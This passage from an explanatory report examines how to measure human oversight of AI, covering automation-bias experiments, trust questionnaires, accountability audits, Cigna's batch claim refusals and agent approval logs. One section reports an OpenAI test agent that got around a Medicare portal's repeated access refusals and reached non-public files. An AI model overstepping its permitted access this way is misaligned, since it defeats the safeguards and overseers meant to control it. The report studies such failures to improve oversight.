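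The other common measures treat each answer as right or wrong. Küper and colleagues counted an answer as right if it lay beyond 60 for a malignant lesion or at 40 or below for a benign one, so someone who stayed undecided in the middle counted as wrong. By this standard, the dermatologists' first answers disagreed with the AI in 1,953 of 5,352 cases:

- In 1,384 of them the AI was right. The dermatologists changed to the right answer 139 times.
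- In the other 569 the dermatologist was right. They kept the right answer 487 times and gave it up 82 times.

The published counts are detailed enough to calculate most of the measures in use from the same set of decisions.

| Measure | What it divides by what | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all answers | 67% |
| Switch fraction | Answers changed to match the AI's ÷ initial disagreements | 11% |
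| Relative AI reliance | Changes from wrong to right ÷ disagreements in which the AI was right | 10% |
| Relative self-reliance | Right answers kept ÷ disagreements in which the person was right | 86% |
| Accuracy after disagreement | Right final answers ÷ initial disagreements | 32% |
| Detection rate | Wrong outputs with a right final answer ÷ all wrong outputs | 44% |
| False override rate | Correct outputs with a wrong final answer ÷ all correct outputs | 30% |

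In the first row, 94 per cent of the agreement existed before the dermatologists saw the advice. The switch fraction shows that they rarely changed their minds, but not whether they should have. The two relative measures address this by separating the disagreements in which the AI was right from those in which the person was right. Here they show that the dermatologists were good at resisting bad advice and very poor at accepting good advice.

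Depending on which definition of over-reliance researchers use, the dermatologists' figure is 56, 14 or 4 per cent:

- The final answer was wrong in 56 per cent of the cases in which the AI was wrong. This includes many cases in which the dermatologist had made the same mistake unprompted.
- The dermatologists gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in 14 per cent of the cases in which they had a right answer to give up.
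- Those same 82 changes make up 4 per cent of all initial disagreements.

Raees and Papangelis found that researchers are split over this. Ten of the 22 experiments in their 2026 review use what they call the traditional view, which judges only whether the final answer was right given the AI's advice, and which would yield the 56 per cent. Ten others use a 2023 approach that measures whether people who initially disagreed with the AI changed their minds when they should have. The remaining two examine whether the technology dominates its users, for better or worse. Raees and Papangelis favour common standards, but the 56 per cent and the 14 per cent measure different things. A patient with a misread lesion is harmed whether the AI misled the doctor or the doctor had already made the same mistake, but someone designing a training course needs to know which happened.

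Over the whole experiment, the dermatologists' accuracy rose from 64 to 65 per cent, while the AI alone would have scored 79 per cent. The strict scoring exaggerates the gap, since the AI never gave an undecided answer and the dermatologists sometimes did. The dermatologists also saw only images, whereas in a clinic they would have had the patient's history as well.

Wrong advice lowered the dermatologists' accuracy by 7 percentage points, while right advice raised it by only 3. The advice still made them slightly more accurate overall because the AI was right about four times as often as it was wrong. If they had reacted in the same way to an AI that was right less than about 69 per cent of the time, its advice would have made them less accurate.

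The 82 cases in which a dermatologist gave up a right answer are clear examples of automation bias, but the 1,245 cases in which a dermatologist kept a wrong answer despite correct advice accounted for far more errors. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less, though those with more than five years in the field gained as much from it as the others. Automation bias may be a larger problem among novices. Raees and Papangelis report that people who lack expertise in a task tend to rely on AI too heavily, especially when the task is complex.

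Attempts to reduce the bias have had mixed results. In the same review, interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven experiments, made it worse in five, and had no clear effect in six. The more successful interventions made people think harder or brought in a second opinion. One example is *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts people before they quickly accept an answer, for instance by making them commit to their own first. Showing users how uncertain the AI was, or giving them similar examples as explanations, had no clear effect. An agency that adds an explanation to each fraud flag therefore can't assume that its officers will catch more errors.

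### What a trust questionnaire predicts

Trust questionnaires mostly ask people how much they agree with statements such as "I believe in the system", which comes from the five-item scale the dermatologists filled in. The best-known questionnaire, by Jian and colleagues, dates from 2000. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) lists it among the field's most cited works. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) cites a count of more than 30 measures of trust, including physiological ones such as heart rate variability.

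To check a questionnaire, researchers often calculate *Cronbach's alpha*, which is close to 1 when people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others. The dermatologists' trust scale had an alpha of 0.9. A high alpha shows that the answers are consistent with one another, but not that they predict what people do. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports a face-matching experiment in which ten questions about attitudes to AI had an alpha of 0.84, yet the total score correlated with none of the other measures. One of these was meant to capture how closely participants followed the recognition system, but it measured how much their accuracy improved with the system's help. A person who followed the system even when it was wrong would have scored poorly on it. This weakens the evidence that the questionnaire does not predict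 compliance.

Patton's review is more informative because it gathers results from 14 articles that measured both trust, by questionnaire, and behaviour. The average correlation was 0.15, so differences in trust account for about 2 per cent of the variation in how much people depended on the automation. Individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest came from a study of six people in which another comparison gave a correlation of −0.16, so the extremes deserve little weight.

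In a later journal version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) add that when experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as people's use of it. A survey taken after a software update could therefore show a marked rise in trust even if staff work much as they did before.

Newer questionnaires do somewhat better. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* compares a scale written specifically for health advice with two general ones. Among 146 people whose first decision differed from the AI's, scores on the new scale had a correlation of 0.35 with reliance on the advice, compared with 0.24 for the Trust in Automated Systems Survey and 0.07 for a scale of people's general propensity to trust. The last figure is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of that size. Specific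 questions seem to help, but even the new scale leaves almost nine-tenths of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

For the dermatologists, trust explained 5.8 per cent of the variation in the weight they gave to advice. Küper and colleagues also report that it explained 24 per cent of the variation in relative AI reliance and 21 per cent in relative self-reliance. Those two figures are probably correlation coefficients misreported as shares of variance, since the test statistics printed beside them imply about 6 and 4 per cent.

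Some trust questionnaires include questions about behaviour, which makes trust and behaviour look more closely linked than they are. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot with nurses and physicians, averages three answers into a trust score, including how likely the person is to act on the recommendation. The pilot records actual acceptance separately. An organisation that used only the average would be mixing an attitude with a forecast of what staff will do.

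*Adjust for Trust* (2025) seems to contradict all of this. Participants rated their trust after every interaction with an AI, and these ratings correlated with the rate at which they then switched to the AI's answer. The correlation was between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on the task.

Two features of the method explain much of the difference. The researchers asked for the trust rating immediately before the behaviour, whereas many studies ask once, at the end. They also pooled all the interactions that followed the same rating and correlated the averages, which removes most of the variation between individuals and between cases. The result therefore shows that people in general switch more often when they trust more, but not that a manager can predict from one officer's rating what she will do with the next flag. Patton's average of 0.15 is the better guide for an annual staff survey that compares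 one officer with another.

When trust affected behaviour, its effect was similar in both bodies of evidence. In *Adjust for Trust*, people with high trust were less likely to reject correct advice and more likely to accept wrong advice. The dermatologists with more trust likewise accepted more good corrections but gave up more right answers. In signal detection terms, higher trust seems to lower the threshold for accepting advice without making people better at telling good outputs from bad. If so, a campaign to raise staff trust would reduce unnecessary overrides but increase missed errors.

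Trust may also affect how closely people monitor a system. When Patton averaged the few studies that tracked where operators looked, people who trusted a system more checked it less, with a correlation of −0.31. That average rests on three correlations from fewer than 50 people. It leaves out a fourth study, in which participants had to click to see extra information, that had the opposite result. If the finding holds up, it matters for oversight because operators can't catch a system's errors if they aren't watching it.

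In Patton's own experiments, people were more likely to use automation when their trust in it was high compared with their confidence in themselves. This fits the behavior of the students who kept overruling a classifier that performed better than they did. A survey that measures operators' trust in the system but not their confidence in their own skill leaves out half of that comparison. Among the dermatologists, however, confidence in the first answer made no difference to the link between trust and reliance. Küper and colleagues inferred confidence from how close the slider was to either end, which may be too rough a measure.

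Researchers continue to find that self-reports differ from behaviour. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes an experiment in which people answered comprehension questions with the help of a conversational bot. Their stated trust differed so much from how they used the bot that the researchers coined the term "trust reliance paradox".

### A good partner and a good result

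Operators may also rate a system by something other than the results they get with it. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña et al., 2025) tested this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and may exchange only a few permitted hints. Each of 241 people played four games with one AI partner and four with another, and earned more money for higher scores. The partners ranged from a bot that moved at random to agents trained by reinforcement learning. After each set, participants rated their teamwork with the bot, including whether they trusted it to do the right thing and whether it was predictable.

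The team's score and the teamwork rating correlated at 0.35. Without the random bot, which nearly everyone could recognise as a very poor partner, the correlation fell to 0.20, so the score explained about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings. An AI's average score with copies of itself predicted the ratings about as well as its score with the actual person. Two agents that did particularly well with unfamiliar AI partners got low ratings from people.

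Siu and colleagues also gave players a button to mark a partner's move as questionable. When players pressed it after the AI had played a card, 43 per cent of the presses followed a card that the AI could have known was unplayable. Obvious blunders like these seem to annoy people and may affect their ratings more than the final score does. The finding comes from a game, and Siu and colleagues expect some of the patterns to differ in other tasks. But the players had a clear score and a financial reason to care about it, which makes the weak link between score and ratings harder to dismiss. A benefits officer who never learns which of her decisions were right has even less reason to base her rating of a system on its results.

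Human oversight also affects what people outside the organisation think of a system. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article in an online psychology magazine, draws on a growing number of studies and reports strong evidence that people are more comfortable with AI, and more willing to see it adopted, when a human is involved. They may expect the human to catch mistakes, show empathy, explain the outcome or take the blame. Even a purely symbolic human role can make the process feel familiar.

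Patients would therefore tend to trust the second hospital more even if its doctors couldn't tell a good plan from a bad one or had no power to change it. Public trust is a poor test of oversight for an auditor because it can rise as soon as a reviewer is appointed. Knowing whether that trust is justified can still be useful, but it requires measuring what the reviewer achieves.

In-Mind cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, and later work by Rieger and colleagues. Where the AI is better than people at a task, people working with it may make slightly better decisions than people alone, but they tend to be less accurate than the AI alone. The meta-analysis covers systems that are now old, so its averages describe how people worked with earlier AI, but the same pattern has appeared since, including among the dermatologists.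 In 2025, Rieger and colleagues examined why highly reliable decision aids so often lead to disappointing joint performance. The results for Douer and Meyer's weak students suggest one reason, which is that people who give too much weight to their own poorer judgement make the joint decisions worse than the system's own. The better the system gets, the more people will be in that position.

### What short experiments leave out

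AI errors are common in laboratory experiments because researchers need enough of them to analyse. The simulated AI was wrong in a fifth of the dermatologists' cases, and even the strong classifier misjudged about one item in eight. If a system made one mistake in a thousand outputs, a participant who judged 100 cases would have less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing one, and the whole dermatology experiment, with its 5,352 decisions, would have contained about five. Experiments with frequent errors may therefore overestimate how often reviewers would catch such a system's mistakes, since reviewers who rarely find any have less reason to look.

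The experiment was also much shorter than real oversight. Each student saw 100 cases with each classifier, which an officer may handle in a day. Douer and Meyer kept their sessions short to avoid fatigue. That is a sound way to test a model that assumes stable behaviour, but it leaves no time for people to develop the learned carelessness that oversight has to withstand. Raees and Papangelis found that most of the experiments they reviewed measure reliance in one-off interactions, and that few follow how it changes over time. The students' task was also easier because they knew within seconds whether they had been right, while a claims officer may find out months later, through an appeal, or never.

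This research also includes few professionals. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices, and seven simulated the AI. The dermatologists are a valuable exception, but they took part in the summer of 2023 and the advice they saw was a number on a slider. A current language model can argue for its recommendation, answer objections, and may produce a long report with no single right answer. Measures that count whether someone accepted or rejected a verdict don't transfer easily to that kind of work. If an officer accepted nine paragraphs of a report and rewrote the tenth, researchers would have to decide whether she had overridden it.

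Finally, the participants had little at stake. The students could lose points and a chance at a small prize, and the dermatologists' slider settings did not affect any patient's treatment. No participant had to justify an override to a manager or risked blame for a missed error. Douer and Meyer expect that when real operators have formal authority but little influence on the outcome, some will interfere more than they should to feel involved, and others will stop trying.

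## Accountability chains in audits, case reports and studies of blame

Nobody in those experiments had to explain a decision to the person it affected, but a benefits officer may have to. When a family asks why its payments stopped, an investigator traces the stoppage back through the records to the people who could have prevented it. An audit of accountability chains does the same for a sample of decisions, including some that nobody has complained about.

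### Following one decision backwards

For a stopped payment at the benefits agency, the auditor would check seven links.

| Link | What the auditor asks | A typical break |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Who decided this claim, and who answers for the system that flagged it? | Two managers who each think the other is in charge |
| Duty | What did the officer have to check? | An instruction to "review the output" and nothing more |
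| Information | What could she see when she decided? | A risk score, with the claim file in another system |
| Time | How long did she have, and how long did she take? | A daily quota that leaves a few seconds per claim |
| Authority to refuse | Could she reject the flag, and what happened to officers who did? | Rejected flags return to the queue until someone confirms them |
| Record | What did she or the system write down at the time? | A log entry that reads "approved" |
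| Power to demand an answer | Who can make the agency explain the decision and put it right? | A letter that mentions neither the system nor the right to appeal |

A login easily supplies the name and a bare record. To check the other links in the chain, the auditor has to sit at the officer's screen, look at her workload and find out what became of the flags she rejected.

An auditor who divides the chain into more links will report a lower score for the same office. If the earlier example had seven links instead of five, the share of intact chains would fall from 86 to 81 per cent. Two agencies can therefore compare their figures only if they checked the same links.

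An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, applies auditors' terms to AI and separates three things that organisations call a "control". The stated control is the rule, for example that a person reviews every AI output. The operating control is whatever puts the rule into practice, such as the reviewer's training, time, access to the underlying documents and freedom to disagree without penalty. The third is evidence that the operating control worked in a given case, such as records of overrides and of what the reviewer considered.

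An agency can have a rule but no mechanism for carrying it out, or a mechanism but no evidence that it was used. An officer who reads every file carefully and writes nothing down exercises control, but her decisions would fail the audit. A low score can therefore mean poor control or poor record-keeping, and the auditor has to find out which.

The same article discusses what triggers a review. If a policy requires extra review for "high-risk" AI, only the systems someone has recognised as high-risk will get it. An auditor who samples from the reviewed decisions will miss those made by unrecognised systems, so she should sample from outcomes instead, such as all stopped payments.

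A full log may still leave out what investigators need. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) separates evidence that staff followed a process from evidence that lets an outsider reconstruct a decision and judge whether the process was adequate. In one example, a payment scores 0.72 on a fraud model and goes through because the threshold for review is 0.75. If the payment proves fraudulent, investigators need to know whether the model scored it correctly and whether 0.75 was a sensible threshold for that kind of payment. The second question concerns whoever set the threshold, who may never have seen the payment.

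### The case for the measure

People who favour this measure and people who count errors start from different questions. A family that has lost its payments wants to know who decided, on what grounds, and how to get the money back. It gains little from learning that officers catch 80 per cent of wrong flags.

*Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) divides accountability into responsibility, auditability and redressability. Responsibility settles who answers to whom, auditability means that those people can show evidence for what they did, and redressability means that someone who suffers harm can obtain a remedy. All three rest on answerability, in which people justify their conduct to an authority that can impose consequences. Without such an authority, nobody can act on the records, even if they are perfect.

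The measure also suits decisions whose correctness nobody can establish quickly. Solozobov points out that, even before anyone knows whether a decision was right, an organisation can check whether its records are enough to reconstruct it. It can also run the check long after the event, without having planned an experiment.

Xia and colleagues give another reason to map duties in advance. Many parties contribute to an AI system, firms claim to own it while disclaiming liability for its effects, and everyone can blame the computer. A map makes it harder to avoid responsibility in any of these ways.

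Their own catalogue, which they present as a first step, consists mostly of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an organisation has defined roles and responsibilities. The answers describe the controls an organisation says it has, so an insurer whose licensed doctors sign every refusal would get a "yes".

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not medically necessary. A Cigna medical director, a doctor employed to review claims, signed the refusal letter. The newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, found that she had refused about 60,000 claims in one month.

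Cigna used a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) to compare each test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis and flag pairs that were not on a list of accepted combinations. Medical directors then signed the refusals in batches. According to internal records, they refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Former employees said that the doctors did not open patients' files, and one remembered processing 50 claims in ten seconds.

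At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for those two months. Alan Muney, the former executive who built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors.

An auditor who looked for a qualified person's name and signature would have passed nearly all of these decisions. The information link was broken if the doctors saw no file, and the time link could hardly have held at 1.2 seconds. An auditor could have discovered this without a special test, because Cigna sent each medical director a monthly scorecard with the number of cases cleared.

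The last link, the appeal, was also weak. Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal. Van Terheyden did, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier diagnosis of the deficiency the test was meant to find. An independent reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. An agency that counted its wrong decisions by counting successful appeals would miss people who paid without appealing.

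Cigna rejects this account. It told ProPublica that the reporting was biased and incomplete, that PxDx was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say doctors could refuse claims without examining them. It also said that its reviews take place after treatment, so they do not deprive anyone of care. In its answer to a lawsuit by patients, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and denied breaking federal benefits law.

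That lawsuit tested whether a signature counts as a decision. The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the system. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected that argument. The judge found that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" was contrary to the plain language of the plan. He also thought that a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not be said to oversee the algorithm.

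The ruling came early in the case, when a judge must assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true. It therefore establishes what the promise of a doctor's decision means, but not what Cigna's doctors actually did.

Whether a plaintiff could challenge Cigna's use of the PxDx algorithm depended on Cigna's own records. A Cigna medical officer stated under oath that every PxDx refusal produces its own letter, and that the files of three of the six plaintiffs contained no such letter. The plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of the system but had no evidence, so the judge found that PxDx had not handled those three insurance claims. The judge dismissed all six plaintiffs' demands for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. The complaint about how Cigna had made its decisions went forward for the plaintiffs whose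 insurance claims had gone through PxDx.

Getting an answer has taken years. ProPublica reported that a committee of the US Congress wrote to Cigna after the first article. In August 2026, lawyers for both sides told the court in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and they proposed a timetable that runs to May 2027 before any trial. An investigator can check an accountability chain after the event, but people with bills of a few hundred dollars each could not have paid for this investigation on their own.

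### A minor breach and a late email

By contrast, an incident in Australia caused little harm but had a poor accountability chain. In June 2026, an AI agent was researching public spending on medicine in an internal OpenAI test, with fewer safeguards than the company's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, the agent first failed to get non-public data from one government institute. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

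The portal repeatedly refused the agent access, but the agent found a way around the refusals and reached public and non-public files. OpenAI's review found that the files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also described the hack as minor but called the situation unacceptable.

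An auditor who measured harm would have almost nothing to record, but news of the breach took weeks to reach someone who could demand an explanation. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed a public tip-off inbox at Services Australia, the agency behind the portal. Staff found the email about a day and a half later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

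OpenAI said it spent the month between discovering the breach and giving notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Albanese told reporters that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that its protocols were inadequate. The government's part of the chain was no better. In Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, a minister concedes that staff checked the inbox once a day. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says investigators would examine why the government's systems had not detected the breach in June.

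The accountability chain lacked a duty to report the breach. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament they would welcome a law on reporting such breaches, and acknowledged that the decision to notify was currently theirs. No police investigation had begun, and HeadTopics reports that the agent had broken no current law. A forum could therefore ask questions, but no authority, in the sense that Xia and colleagues use, could impose consequences. The government has since accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including mandatory reporting and a new regulator.

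The direct harm was small because of what the portal happened to hold. For 84 days the Australian government could not have known that, because it didn't know about the incident. This is the best argument for scoring the accountability chain separately from the damage, since an organisation that waits for a serious harm before examining its reporting line will examine it too late.

### The moral crumple zone

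Cigna's doctors illustrate an objection to the whole approach, which is that the human operator nearest an automated system can take the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, protecting the system and the organisation behind it. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. An agency that must show a name on each decision has a reason to put a clerk's name there, which makes the clerk the crumple zone.

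The work itself can make her less able to bear that responsibility. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), the social psychologist Nicolas Spatola reports from his own research that people came to rely more over time on AI assistance that gave direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. He warns that this kind of oversight turns into "procedural theater". An officer could have all seven links in her first week and be a much poorer check in her second year, while still being formally named as responsible.

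The reply is that an accountability chain is broken by definition if the person who signs lacks information or authority. If the former employees' account is right, an audit using this definition would count the 300,000 Cigna refusals as failures of accountability-chain integrity, and the company would gain nothing by adding signatures. The refusals would also fail Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, which include causal power and knowledge of the situation.

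I think the reply works as a definition, but it has two practical problems. The organisation usually fills in the record, and "had adequate information" is an easy box to tick. An auditor can also check every link for the person who signed and never examine anyone else. At Cigna, the more important decisions were made higher up. ProPublica describes a 2014 presentation about adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. Officials expected the change to lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year of claims that the company had been paying, saving about $2.4 million annually. They added the test even though they noted that it would create a "negative customer experience". Someone who wanted to contest those refusals would learn more from the people in that meeting than from a doctor who signed off on a batch of 50.

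### Whom people blame

*In the loop, out of sync*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, describes two online experiments with 780 participants that examined whether ordinary people also stop at the nearest person when assigning responsibility. Participants read about a hospital where an AI system for ranking patients by urgency wrongly gave someone a low priority, and the patient died. They then rated how responsible four parties were: the AI system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

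The first experiment in *In the loop, out of sync* (260 people) varied the nurse's control over the AI system. The system could act only with her approval, or she could step in when necessary, or it ran without her once the hospital had switched it on. Participants rated her almost the same in the first two versions, in line with Douer and Meyer's model, although lawyers and regulators attach much weight to whether a person must approve each action or may only interrupt it. Both ratings differed from the third by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect. For the IT staff and the board the difference was smaller, at more than 0.73 standard deviations, and ratings of the AI system hardly changed.

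The second experiment (520 people) also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions (whether it responded to the morally relevant reasons, and whether someone understood what it could do). When the system failed these conditions, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, but their blame of the nurse did not change significantly. The increases were statistically significant but modest. The flaws accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in blame for the IT staff and 3 per cent for the board, setting aside the effect of the nurse's position.

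These results partly support both sides. When an organisation has built a bad system, people do blame it as well as the operator, which a pure crumple-zone account would not predict. But participants who blamed the board more did not blame the nurse less. They seem to have judged her by her position when the patient died, whether or not the hospital had given her a system that anyone could oversee.

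The experiments didn't separately vary how much time the imaginary nurse had, what she could see, or whether a colleague had got into trouble for overruling the system. According to the reply to Elish, those are the links that would excuse her, so the experiments don't show whether people would take them into account. The ratings also don't establish who deserved the blame. They are useful to an auditor mainly as a warning that complaints and press coverage are likely to focus on whoever was closest to what happened.

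### AI systems as auditors

*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) tested how well a language model can trace a fault to its source by reading reports. Six AI agents ran a simulated supply chain, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop. Each agent completed its step and filed a report, in which it could raise an alarm and name the step where it thought a fault had begun. In half of the runs, the experimenter planted a fault at one of the first five steps. Another language model, the auditor, then read the reports and had to say where the fault came from. Two models played the agents in separate series, and neither served as auditor.

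The auditor mostly repeated what the agents had written. In 95 per cent of cases, it named a step that an agent had already named. When the goods were sound but an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent step in 34 per cent of runs with one model playing the agents and in 63 per cent with the other. When the goods were sound and every agent stayed silent, the auditor correctly made no accusation in any of 7,996 runs. It had trouble when there was a real fault and no agent had identified its source.

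The table gives the share of faults that the auditor traced correctly when GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, played the agents.

| | Agents' reports | Same reports without the agents' conclusions | Original documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent had named the right step | 70.5% | 55.7% | 76.7% |
| No agent had named the right step | 4.1% | 45.2% | 60.3% |

When the suggestions were wrong, the auditor did much worse than the 20 per cent expected from guessing at random among the five steps. The information it needed was available, since the same model found the right step in 60 per cent of these cases when given the original documents. Arslan then deleted the clause giving the suspected origin from each report and left the observations unchanged. Accuracy rose more than tenfold in cases where the agents had been wrong, and fell by about 15 percentage points where they had been right.

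Whether to delete the clause therefore depends on how often the agents are wrong. By Arslan's figures, the gain and the loss balance when the agents miss the true source in about 26 per cent of cases. The break-even point is almost the same when Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, plays the agents. In a second simulation, of a software delivery process, the deletion caused no measurable loss when the agents were right and helped even more when they were wrong. An organisation would have to estimate its own numbers on test cases.

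The agents and the main auditor were small, outdated models. Arslan repeated the test with two stronger auditors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and deleting the clause still raised accuracy by 8.5 to 39 points when the agents had been wrong. The result matters most for an organisation that counts a second AI system's approval as a link in its accountability chain. If the second system reads only the first system's conclusions, its approval adds a record to the chain but hardly any checking.

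### Chains of delegated agents

Each case so far has centred on a recognisable decision, such as a refused claim. The decisions are much harder to identify when a person gives a goal to an AI agent that divides it up and passes the parts to other agents. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind argue that delegation has to transfer authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. Existing systems mostly transfer only the task.

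Solozobov identifies three ways in which a network of agents breaks an accountability chain. The decision is spread over many small steps, with no obvious one to examine. Different companies hold different pieces of the evidence. It also becomes unclear whether the person who set the goal, the maker of an agent or the provider of a tool should answer for the result. Solozobov's six-part template for recording a decision can be filled in almost completely for a system of fixed rules, but not at all for a network of agents.

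That comparison is one researcher's analysis of his own template and includes no test on working systems. The Medicare case suggests that it may be too pessimistic. Weeks after the event, OpenAI could reconstruct which portal its agent had entered, how it got in and what it had read. But one company had run the agent and kept the records. If the agent had passed the job to another firm's agent, the company would also have needed that firm's records.

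Longer chains also score lower because they have more hand-overs that can fail. If each hand-over has a 99 per cent chance of leaving a complete and true record, and failures are independent, a chain of ten hand-overs will be intact about 90 per cent of the time, and a chain of a hundred about 37 per cent. An organisation can hide this by counting the whole task as one decision with one owner, so an auditor needs to know what the organisation counted as a decision.

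Tomašev and colleagues borrow a term from the study of organisations, the *zone of indifference*, for the range of instructions that people carry out without thinking. An AI agent will normally carry out any request that does not trigger one of its safety rules. A request that starts out slightly wrong can therefore pass down a long chain of agents, each acting as an "unthinking router". Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents should stop at ambiguous requests and either question them or ask a person to confirm. Arslan's results suggest that agents that raise more queries may also raise more false alarms, which an AI auditor would then tend to repeat.

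Arslan told the agents either that each was individually responsible for raising problems or that they shared the responsibility. Arslan had expected shared responsibility to reduce reporting more when six companies ran the chain than when one did, but it did not. Spreading responsibility over a larger group of people is a familiar worry, and this experiment gives no sign of the same weakness in language models, at least when they play six roles in a simple supply chain.

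Most proposals for long chains put a person back at selected points. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter limits on steps that nobody can undo, such as a financial trade or a deleted database, than on drafts and other reversible work. The Mondaq article points out that someone who approves a goal at the start has not approved the data, tools and permissions that the agents go on to use. An expert who spends five minutes on each approval can handle 96 in an eight-hour day, and Tomašev and colleagues leave open how many agents one person can oversee without tiring or making too many errors. When there are more approvals than its experts can handle, the organisation can hire more experts, slow the agents down, or name an owner who answers for the whole run without having seen its steps. The last option is the cheapest, but it makes the owner a crumple zone unless the owner also decides what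 the agents may access or change and can shut them off.

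## Activity logs and planted-error tests in working systems

AI agents that write code or move money leave a time-stamped record of their actions, so an owner who never watched a run can still look up most of it afterwards. The same log usually records when a person approved an action, refused it or interrupted the agent. These logs cover months of real work, which laboratory experiments can't match, but they rarely record whether an action was a mistake.

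### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, edits a programmer's files and runs commands on her computer. By default she has to approve each action, but she can switch to automatic approval and can interrupt the agent at any time. In February 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of millions of interactions with Claude Code and with other software that uses its models. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users ran about 20 per cent of their sessions with full automatic approval, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Over the same range, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from about 5 to 9 per cent. A turn is the work that follows one message from the user.

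Experienced users appear to have given up much of their control if an auditor measures it by the share of actions they approve, but to exercise nearly twice as much if the auditor counts interruptions. Anthropic explains this as a change in strategy. Users who approve every step seldom need to interrupt because they can refuse an action, while users who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. Both can stop the agent, so on this reading they have the same control and use it differently.

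The figures have other possible explanations. Anthropic points out, in text that appears in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that manual approval is the default, so part of the change may come from users adjusting the product to their preferences as they learn it. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group among experienced users.

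The interruption rate also depends on whether it is counted per turn or per action, because an agent that works alone for longer does more in each turn. Suppose that a new user's turns contain 5 actions and an experienced user's contain 20. Five interruptions in 100 turns are then one per 100 actions, while nine in 100 turns are fewer than one per 200. The rate would have nearly doubled per turn and more than halved per action. These turn lengths are invented, but real ones vary enormously. According to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki, the longest one in a thousand turns lasted about 42 minutes or more.

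An interruption doesn't necessarily mean that the user has caught an error. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that people develop a better sense of when to step in. Some surely do, but a user may also interrupt because she has changed her mind about what she wants.

Claude also pauses to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks it does so more than twice as often as people interrupt it. These pauses help, but an auditor should not count them as user vigilance, because they happen only when Claude recognises that it is unsure.

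### Why an override rate needs an error rate

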